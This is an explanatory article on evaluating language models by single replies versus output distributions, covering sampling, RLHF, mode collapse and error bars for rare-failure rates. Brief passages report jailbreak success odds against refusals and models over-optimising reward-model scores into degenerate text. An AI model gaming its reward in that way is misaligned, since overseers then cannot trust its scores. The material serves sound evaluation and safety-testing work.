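# Judging AI models by single outputs or by output distributions

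## What an output distribution is, and how people judge models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its prompt is everything it receives before it answers, including any earlier conversation. Its output (or response) is one complete reply. Most systems that run these models choose the words of a reply partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of each possible reply.

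People who train models, test them or run them for the public mostly read single replies. They make a per-response judgement when they judge each reply without looking at any other, and a distribution-level judgement when they draw many replies and judge the model by the set, either by averaging the scores or by reading the replies together. The two can lead to different verdicts. For example, if a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 1,000 replies, someone who reads only one reply will almost certainly pass the model.

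### How a model draws a reply

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the steps with a toy customer-support agent whose context so far is "refund order please". The model computes a score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The example has only four candidates, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. The decoder, the part of the software that picks the token, then draws one at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the decoder draws an end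 marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling a reply token by token therefore gives an exact draw from the distribution over whole replies. That distribution is too large to write out, because by Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of just twenty tokens. But anyone who can run the model can draw from the distribution as often as their computing resources allow. Drawing again from the same model on the same prompt is called resampling.

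A setting called temperature changes the odds. The decoder divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so a low T concentrates probability on the top token and a high T spreads it out. For the toy agent, the four probabilities, in percent, move like this:

| T | look up the order | escalate the case | ask for clarification | deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
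| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The last column matters most for anyone worried about rare outputs. The model's scores are the same in all three rows, yet the customer's chance of a flat denial rises from about 0.1% to about 8%. Other common settings, top-k and top-p sampling, set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescale the rest, which can remove some rare replies. An output distribution therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings, so a failure rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

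Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step instead of drawing one at random. It is convenient because its output is nearly repeatable, and it remains in wide use, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026). But it shows only one reply per prompt, and that reply need not be the most likely one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has ten equally likely endings, each full reply that starts with A has probability 0.06. If B has one ending with probability 0.9, that full reply has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A, so it produces a reply one-sixth as likely as that B reply. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against judging models on greedy outputs, describes the greedy reply as the most probable whole reply. That isn't always true, but the paper's objection that greedy testing replaces a distribution with a single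 point still holds.

A single output can reveal little about the range of replies a model might give. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which five open models answered 313 harmful requests, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them over the 10,000 draws. The 74 percent includes every request that drew even one harmful reply in 10,000, so it is not the chance that any given reply is harmful. An automatic judge also classified all the replies, and wrongly flagging one in several thousand as harmful would inflate the figure. Still, for many of these requests, a harmless greedy reply was weak evidence that the model would always refuse.

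Setting the temperature to zero, which in most software means greedy decoding, does not quite guarantee the same reply every time either. Hydari and Iqbal trace this to servers processing many users' prompts in one batch. The batch size can change the rounding in the arithmetic, and if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change is enough to make the model pick the other token, which changes the text after it.

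### Notation, and two sources of variation

Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x. A judge is the person or model that decides whether an output has some property, and h(y) is the judge's verdict: 1 if the output is harmful (or has whatever other defect is at issue), 0 if not. Judges normally read the prompt as well, but leaving it out keeps the formulas short. The prompt risk is the average of h over the outputs to one prompt:

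r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · h(y)

Angell and colleagues call this quantity query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. They stress that a single output either shows the behaviour or does not, while the probability of the behaviour can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One harmless reply is almost as likely at a prompt risk of 5 percent as at a prompt risk of zero.

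Real users send many different prompts. If q(x) is the share of prompt x in real use, the deployment rate is the average of prompt risk over prompts:

R = Σ_x q(x) · r(x)

Verdicts on a model's outputs vary for two reasons: the prompts differ, and so do the draws on any one prompt. The same deployment rate can come from either. Imagine a model that gives a harmful reply one time in ten whatever the prompt, and another that always gives a harmful reply to a tenth of prompts and never to the rest. Both have a deployment rate of 10 percent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For 0-or-1 verdicts it reads:

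total variance = variance of r(x) across prompts + average of r(x) · (1 − r(x))

Both imaginary models have a total variance of 0.09. For the model that fails at random, all of that variance is in the second term, and resampling almost any prompt a few dozen times would expose the problem. The model with the bad tenth of prompts has all of its variance in the first term, so the tester learns nothing by resampling and has to try new prompts.

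Wang measured both parts for pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between draws was typically larger. The benchmarks mostly tested abilities such as mathematics and coding, so the split may well be different for harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues observe that most safety testing involves searching for new prompts and drawing only one or a few outputs for each.

Repeated draws add up. If a prompt has risk p, one draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one harmful output in k draws is therefore

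1 − (1 − p)^k

*Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of p = 0.01 and k = 16, where the chance of at least one harmful output is about 15 percent. This chance is close to kp when kp is small, but not when kp is larger. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk. That produces an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 percent, because some days have two or three and others have none. When the prompts differ, the chance of no harmful output is the product of 1 − r(x) over all the prompts, where r(x) is the risk for prompt x. Jones and colleagues use this product to compute the risk of a whole deployment.

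### Verdicts on single replies

The simplest way to judge a single response is to rate it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from human preferences, gives a typical scale from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful reply to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Chat products often reduce this to a thumbs up or thumbs down.

More commonly, developers show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some early projects let the person rate the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, but used only its direction for training. The preferred reply may still be poor, since both can be wrong. Although this method uses two outputs, it is a form of per-response judgement, because the person is asked only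 which reply is better and not whether the two are suspiciously alike, contradict each other, or lean the same way.

In the notation, h(y) is a pass or fail mark. Sometimes a program can assign it, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. For harm, the mark usually depends on a judge model's score and a threshold that somebody had to choose. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful, so a reply that scored 0.5 was recorded as 0.

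Live systems add a filter, or monitor, that automatically checks outputs and can flag or block them. OpenAI lists such classifiers as one layer of its safeguards, alongside refusals learned in training and offline detection. A filter has to judge each reply before the user sees it, so it cannot wait for a thousand resamples. The distinction between judging single outputs and judging distributions is not perfectly sharp, though, because OpenAI also worked on safeguards for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra that use context from more than one conversation.

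### How such verdicts train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these verdicts to change the model. In the basic recipe that Lambert describes, developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between replies and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each reply as a whole rather than token by token. Finally, the first model generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

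A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its scores too hard can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With s(x, y) for the score, p₀ for the starting model and p for the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

average of s(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over the trained model's own outputs, of log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the trained model gives high probability to replies that the starting model almost never gave. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

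Lambert derives the exact distribution that would maximise this quantity. It gives each reply a probability proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β). If two replies were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about seven times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Two replies with the same score keep the ratio they had before training. Only the penalty, which compares whole distributions, preserves that ratio, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model spreads its probability among replies with equal scores. Without the penalty, a model that always gave one top-scoring reply would do as well as a model that varied among fifty. This is one way mode collapse can happen, where outputs concentrate on a few answers although many would be acceptable.

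Newer algorithms judge sets of outputs less than they appear to. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) counts Group Relative Policy Optimization among the three foundational methods. This algorithm samples a group of outputs for one prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In its basic form, it still scores each output separately.

### Three decisions

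An overseer has three decisions to make, and a judgment of a single reply can be good evidence for one decision but poor evidence for another.

One question is whether to let a particular output through. The answer depends on that output, not on the other replies the model might have given. If the output contains working instructions for a weapon, it makes no difference to the reader that the prompt had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing them.

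Another question is whether to release the model. The answer depends on the distribution and hardly at all on any single reply, because a released model will produce millions or billions of replies. Developers' own evidence describes distributions. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to its other recent models, and OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with a predecessor on difficult requests from real use and from testers who tried to break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

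Even a published rate may not be enough to decide what to do about a model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the time on a set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get past refusals) that seek help with cyberattacks. If every prompt had the same 8.5 percent chance of working on each try, an attacker who sent one prompt ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. If instead a fixed 8.5 percent of the prompts always worked and the rest never did, sending a randomly chosen prompt ten times would succeed no more often than sending it once. The average is the same in both cases, but a developer would want quite different repairs.

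The remaining decision is what to reward in training. It is more awkward than the others because rewards go to single replies but change the whole distribution, including replies that no judge ever read. A rule that looks right for every reply it scores can still produce a set of replies that nobody would have chosen. An overseer therefore needs to know when judging replies one at a time is enough, and when the decision depends on something that can only be seen in a set of replies.

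## Properties that only a set of outputs can have

Prompt risk is the average of a mark, h(y), that a judge can give to each output without seeing any other. Mean quality is also an average of separate marks. Diversity can't be measured by judging outputs one at a time, because it depends on how they differ from each other. Separate marks for a thousand of a model's poems don't show how varied the poems are, since no mark records whether two poems are alike.

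### How many outputs a judge needs at once

One way to sort these properties is by the fewest outputs needed to estimate each one without bias, meaning that the estimates are right on average over many draws.

| Property | Outputs needed | A single reading |
|---|---|---|
| harm rate, mean quality | 1 | the mark for one output |
| agreement between draws | 2 | whether two outputs say the same thing |
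| squared distance from a target share | 2 | a product of two marks, explained below |
| worst of k | k | the lowest mark among k outputs |
| number of different answers in k tries | k | a count |

With the prompt fixed, write p(y) for the probability of output y. A one-output property has the form Σ p(y) · s(y), where s(y) is the mark given to y. The chance that two independent draws are identical is Σ p(y)². Long replies almost never match word for word, so researchers usually measure how similar they are instead. *SetPO* (2026), a method for keeping a model's reasoning varied during training, scores the similarity of two whole replies from 0 to 1 and bases its diversity measure on each reply's average similarity to another draw. With 512 outputs, there are 130,816 pairs to average over.

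Balance between women and men in a model's pictures is a property of a set of outputs, even though each picture can be scored separately. Let f(y) be 1 if picture y shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man. The average of f is the share of women, m. An overseer wants to know how far m is from a target, say one half. The squared distance (m − ½)² is the average of (f(y) − ½) · (f(y′) − ½) over two independent draws y and y′. A single picture can't replace the pair, because (f(y) − ½)² is ¼ whether the picture shows a woman or a man.

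A judge can find the worst of k outputs by scoring each one separately and keeping the individual scores. Suppose one model always scores 3 out of 5, and another scores 5 half the time and 1 the other half. Both average 3, but the expected worst score among four outputs is 3 for the first model and 1.25 for the second. Judging variety, however, requires reading the outputs together. *RISE-RL* (2026) gives a judge model two sets of six responses to one creative-writing prompt and asks which set is more varied in expression. The instructions tell the judge not to choose a set for having the best individual response.

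A test that needs many outputs can be less strict than one that judges each output separately. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that build a whole text by gradually removing noise. Its main measure compares generated texts with real ones through pairwise similarities. If a share ε of otherwise perfect outputs is bad, the measure is at most 2ε². With 1 percent bad outputs, the measure is at most 0.0002, while the failure rate is 0.01.

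### Why averaged marks cannot see collapse

Let s(y) be any score that depends only on the prompt and the output y, and let y* be an output with the highest score. If a model gives each output y with probability p(y), its average score Σ p(y) · s(y) cannot exceed s(y*). A model that always answers y* reaches this maximum, so no model with varied outputs can beat it, and any model that sometimes gives a lower-scoring output has a lower average.

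This happens with scores that researchers use. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's texts are to a second, fixed language model, and researchers treat lower values as better. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, prove that a generator gets the best possible value by always emitting the sequence that is most likely under the scoring model. Even a perfect copy of the scoring model does worse, because it sometimes emits less likely texts. Researchers often also report the entropy of the words within each text, which falls when a text repeats a few words. Because this entropy is computed within each text, it doesn't show whether all the texts are the same. Franca and Tong demonstrate this with a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus and emits the same sequence on every draw. Its perplexity was 19.6, compared with 20.7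 for a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its word entropy was also higher.

That program's output is gibberish, so a better judge of single texts would have rejected it. But a better judge would not have noticed the repetition. Jiang and colleagues took one passage of real web text and copied it 512 times:

| 512 texts | Perplexity | Word entropy within texts |
|---|---|---|
| all different | 15.14 | 5.443 |
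| one passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |

In one test on short passages, repeating 64 texts eight times each hardly changed perplexity, which went from 25.96 to 25.69, but MAUVE, a measure that compares whole collections of texts, fell from 0.96 to 0.06.

### Three texts can match a whole collection

Reporting several averages may still not show how varied a model's outputs are. Jiang and colleagues prove that for any distribution over a finite collection of equally long texts, another distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same perplexity and mean word entropy. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of those two averages more precise.

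The result is a case of Carathéodory's theorem. If each output receives d marks, those marks are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. The model's average marks are the mean of these points, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. By the theorem, any weighted mean of points in d dimensions is also a weighted mean of at most d + 1 of them. Two outputs are therefore enough to match any one average, and 21 are enough to match the averages on a rubric with twenty criteria.

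The proof works by discarding outputs. Suppose more than d + 1 outputs have positive probability. Keeping the d averages and the total probability fixed imposes d + 1 linear conditions, fewer than the number of probabilities, so it is possible to raise some probabilities and lower others without changing the averages or the total. Continuing in the same direction eventually brings at least one output's probability to zero. Repeating this with the outputs that are left eventually reduces their number to d + 1 or fewer.

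A thousand different replies might average 3.7 out of 5. A model that gives only two replies, one marked 4 with probability 0.7 and one marked 3 with probability 0.3, has the same average. The *Open CDLM* result requires texts of equal length because perplexity divides a total score by a total number of tokens. If lengths vary, there are three averages to match, and four texts are enough.

The theorem shows that such a tiny distribution exists, not that training will find it. Averages can also reveal some properties of a distribution. If a judge scores each reply 1 when it is a particular joke and 0 otherwise, the average score is the joke's probability. This requires someone to think of the joke beforehand.

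### What this means for training

Expected reward, Σ p(y) · s(y), is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from answer A to answer B changes it by 0.01 times the difference in their rewards, regardless of the probabilities of other answers. Moving all the probability to a top-scoring answer therefore never lowers expected reward, so a model can always maximize it by giving a single answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) covers the case where every answer is either right or wrong, in which always giving the same right answer gives the same expected reward as spreading probability across all the right answers.

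A tie of this kind allows collapse but doesn't force it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the training process breaks the tie. They analyse an idealised model with one adjustable score per answer. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that two good answers with reward 1 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with reward 0 has probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers exceed it by 0.2, and their scores rise in the proportion 0.10 to 0.06. The more common answer therefore becomes more probable relative to the other, although it is no better. This drift requires a worse answer in the distribution, because when all the answers earn the same reward, none exceeds the average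 and the probabilities don't change.

The KL penalty changes the optimum to the distribution that Lambert derives:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, put p* into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange:

average of s(y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum.

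Under this formula, any answer that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But a probability above zero can still be tiny. If two answers were equally likely before training, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities after training is exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which is a split of 88 percent to 12 percent. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, the same reward gap produces a ratio of e^100, and in practice nobody will see the lower-reward answer. If a judge's scores vary by 0.1 for no good reason, training turns that variation into a strong preference.

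When two good answers earn equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change, so one that was rare before training stays rare relative to a common one, however small β is. Dymetman also points out that a real model usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training selects among imperfect ones. His toy example has five possible answers, three of them right. One candidate model has nearly the ideal spread over the right answers but is wrong 7 percent of the time. Another gives a single right answer 88 percent of the time and is wrong 2 percent of the time. With his numbers, the concentrated model scores higher on the penalised objective once β drops below about 0.064.

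### A random digit and a software engineer

When a user asks a model for a random digit from 0 to 9, any digit is a correct answer, so a judge who sees one output at a time will give full marks to a model that always answers 7. Two identical digits in a row are grounds for some suspicion, because a fair model would produce them only one time in ten. A fair model would produce five in a row only once in 10,000 times.

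More variety is not always better, though. If the user asks the model to flip a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the model should usually answer heads. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state, and reports that a diversity reward that ignored the target distribution made sampling worse than no training.

When a user asks an image model for a picture of "a software engineer", a man or a woman is a reasonable answer, but a hundred pictures of men would misrepresent the profession. Giving each picture a fixed score can't correct this by itself. If one gender scores higher, the model with the highest expected score draws only that gender, and if the scores are equal, every proportion of men and women does equally well. A model can also be balanced without being diverse. If it produces the same picture of a man half the time and the same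 picture of a woman the other half, it is perfectly balanced but has only two outputs.

### Pointwise and distributional constraints

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes two kinds of requirement. A pointwise constraint applies to every output, for example that every text must be about sports. A distributional constraint applies to the whole collection, for example that half the texts must mention a female character. One text about cooking shows that a model breaks the sports rule, but no single text can show that it breaks the rule about female characters. Safety requirements can also be pointwise, such as "never give instructions for a weapon", or distributional, such as "be harmful in at most one reply in 10,000".

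Khalifa and colleagues write both kinds of constraint as conditions on the average of a feature f(y) that is 1 or 0. A pointwise constraint requires an average of 1, and a distributional constraint requires a specified value between 0 and 1. Among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, they aim for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model p₀. For a pointwise constraint, this is the starting model with every output that violates the constraint removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. For a distributional constraint, it is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(λ · f(y)), where λ is a number still to be found.

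This has the same form as the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty, with λ · f(y) in place of s(y)/β. So scoring each output separately can produce balance if the scores are the right size, but finding that size requires looking at a set of outputs. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample from the starting model, reweight it and adjust λ until the average of f reaches the target. Their starting model wrote biographies, of which 7.4 percent were about women. Raising that share to one half means multiplying the odds by 12.5, which makes λ about 2.5. Doubling λ would raise the share to 93 percent.

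In the experiment, the share of biographies about women rose from 7.4 to about 36 percent. It fell short of the target because the trained model, a version of the small 2019 model GPT-2, only approximated the ideal distribution. The method could also apply both kinds of constraint at once. When the target was for every biography to be about a sports figure and half to be about women, 93 percent were about sports figures and 32 percent were about women.

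The paper's comparison methods for pointwise constraints produced very little variety. When the task was to write very positive text, a model trained to find the most likely text that met the constraint produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. A model trained with a reward and a KL penalty produced that sentence 4,418 times and one other sentence 3,560 times, and both sentences satisfied the constraint.

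### A judge who remembers

A judge can penalize repetition while reading one output at a time, by remembering earlier outputs and marking down repeats. Each mark then depends on the earlier outputs as well, so the same joke gets a higher mark the first time than the fifth. The judge is therefore evaluating a set, even though the outputs arrive in sequence.

Several training and measurement methods evaluate responses in relation to one another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) scores each response by the share of the others in its group that differ from it. If only two of four jokes are essentially the same, those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. Sinha and colleagues divide an answer's reward by its frequency in the group, so an answer that appears four times in eight draws gets a quarter of the reward it would get if it appeared once. *I've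 Seen How This Goes* (2026) gives a language model the other responses and measures how surprising the next one still is. The resulting diversity score depends partly on which model is used.

If an output earns a point whenever it differs from the previous one, the average mark is 1 − Σ p(y)². This mark is not linear in the probabilities, so the argument that a single answer can always be optimal fails. For the random digit, a model that always answers 7 now earns 0, while a model that gives each digit equally often earns 0.9.

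However, the judge has to keep updating its memory as the model changes. If it learns the model's most common clichés before training starts, marks them down, and never updates the list, each output has a fixed mark again. The optimum can then be a single answer, though probably a less familiar one.

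## How many outputs it takes to know a rate

A judge can measure a harm rate one output at a time, but it takes a lot of outputs. Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from real use, takes one output for each and finds f failures. The tester then estimates the deployment rate R as f/n. Each output fails with probability R, whether the risk is in a few prompts or in all of them, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

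The standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is √(R(1 − R)/n). When R is small, the standard error is about 1/√(nR) as a fraction of R, where nR is the expected number of failures, so relative precision depends on how many failures turn up. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 1,000 outputs, that means judging about 100,000 outputs.

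### Few failures, or none

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged developers to publish a standard error with every score, at a time when most question-and-answer tests had no error bars. Its recommended 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks is approximately normally distributed.

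With little data, the approximation is poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. If there are no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails.

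For rare failures the trouble persists in much larger samples. An exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson devised in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate at which a tester would have only a 2.5 percent chance of finding so few failures, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of finding so many. For 3,000 outputs, the two methods give these 95 percent intervals:

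| Failures in 3,000 | Normal approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | −0.03% to 0.10% | 0.001% to 0.19% |
| 3 | −0.01% to 0.21% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10 | 0.13% to 0.54% | 0.16% to 0.61% |

Bowyer and colleagues find that the exact interval is wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval. For an overseer who wants an upper limit on harm, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

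When the tester finds no failures, only the upper limit matters, and the whole 5 percent can go on that side. The limit is the rate p at which n harmless outputs in a row would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n outputs fails, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 outputs, the limit is 0.1 percent, and a limit of one in a million takes 3 million outputs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, and they also apply it to subgroups of patients. Limits for subgroups are much looser because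 subgroups have fewer cases. If 300 of the 3,000 outputs are in Spanish and none of them fails, the limit for Spanish is 1 percent, ten times the limit for the full set.

The bound also applies only to the prompts the tester sampled from. Three thousand harmless outputs from one prompt bound the risk for that prompt only. A bound on ordinary use doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the prompts most likely to make the model fail.

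### New prompts or more draws

A tester who can afford a fixed number of outputs has to choose between many prompts with one draw each and fewer prompts with several draws. Write σ_between² and σ_within² for the two parts of the total variance, between prompts and between draws on the same prompt. With n prompts and k draws on each, the variance of the estimated rate is

σ_between²/n + σ_within²/(nk)

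A budget of B outputs fixes nk at B, so the second term is the same however the tester divides the budget. The first term falls as n rises, so the best choice is one draw on each of B prompts.

Miller works through a case in which every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, so that σ_between² is 1/12 and σ_within² is 1/6. With those values, 1,000 outputs give the following standard errors:

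| Prompts | Draws on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |

Adding repeat samples to the original budget still helps, but less than adding new prompts would. In this case, a second draw on every prompt cuts the variance by a third, and further draws can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts instead would cost the same as the second draw and halve the variance.

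The argument assumes that writing a new prompt costs nothing. If an expert has to write each one, the best number of draws per prompt is √((c_prompt/c_draw) · (σ_within²/σ_between²)), where c_prompt is the cost of writing a prompt and c_draw is the cost of drawing and judging an output. With Miller's variances and prompts that cost 50 times as much as draws, the best number is ten.

The error bar has to match the design of the test. A tester who treats ten draws on each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results will report a standard error of 1.6 points when the real one is 3.2. Treating related prompts as independent also makes the standard error too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

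Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. In a true-or-false example with the same uniform spread of probabilities, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between draws but triples the variance between questions, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

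### When the prompts are fixed

Sometimes the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter. For example, a developer may want to know how often a model complies with a specific list of 200 requests that it must refuse. Because these prompts aren't a sample from a larger set, σ_between²/n drops out of the formula. The remaining error is σ_within²/(nk), and with n fixed at 200, only more draws per prompt can reduce it.

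The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), around the difference between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, illustrates the difference with 22 models. The simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on the test itself while the evidence for a difference on similar questions remains weak. NIST also proposes a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It asks evaluators to state which accuracy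 they are reporting. A separate NIST draft on how to run automated tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

Repeated draws also help testers compare two models on a limited set of questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. With separate error bars, two models that each solve about half the questions must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. If the tester subtracts the scores question by question and averages over many draws, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. The subtraction removes much of the variation in difficulty, since similar models tend to find the same questions hard, and the extra draws reduce most of the remaining variation.

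### Equal rates from different failures

Sampling one output per prompt is the best way to estimate an average failure rate, but it can't show whether the failures are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. Take again a model that fails at random on every prompt and one that always fails on a few, now each with a 1 percent failure rate. With one output per prompt, their results follow the same distribution, however many prompts the tester tries.

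Drawing a second output for each prompt distinguishes the two models. The chance that two draws on a random prompt both fail is the average of r(x)², which equals R² + σ_between². This is 1 in 10,000 for the first model and 1 in 100 for the second. With two draws on each of 1,000 prompts, the tester should expect 0.1 double failures from the first model and 10 from the second.

The tester can find out with fewer draws by drawing once on each of 1,000 prompts and then redrawing only on the ten or so that failed. Nearly all of the redraws will be harmless for the first model, and all of them will fail for the second. This takes about 1 percent more draws than the single-draw design. The tester should still calculate the rate from the first draws only, because the redrawn prompts were chosen for having failed.

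Real tests show the same pattern, though it is weaker. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and more of the variation was between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent from one attempt to the next.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

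Everything so far assumes that the marks are right. Let a be the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and b its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The measured rate m is then on average

m = a · R + b · (1 − R)

Suppose 0.01 percent of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful outputs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 0.109 percent, almost eleven times the true rate, and about 92 percent of the flagged outputs are harmless. Collecting more outputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

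Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two errors cancel at a rate of b/(b + 1 − a), which is about 1 percent for the judge in the example, so that judge will overstate the rate of any rarer harm.

If a and b are known, the tester can solve the equation for R:

R = (m − b)/(a − b)

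Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. With the numbers above, it returns exactly 0.01 percent. But if the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent and the tester thinks it is 0.09 percent, the corrected rate is 0.021 percent, about twice the true rate. If the tester thinks it is 0.11 percent, the corrected rate is negative.

Usually people estimate a and b by labelling some outputs themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's. With n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless outputs in that labelled set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

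[m(1 − m)/n + R² · a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − R)² · b(1 − b)/n₀] / (a − b)²

When R is tiny, the last term in the brackets is the main concern. With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, that term alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.035 points, more than three times the true rate, even if the judge has marked an unlimited number of test outputs. Reducing the standard error to half the true rate would take about 490,000 labelled harmless outputs.

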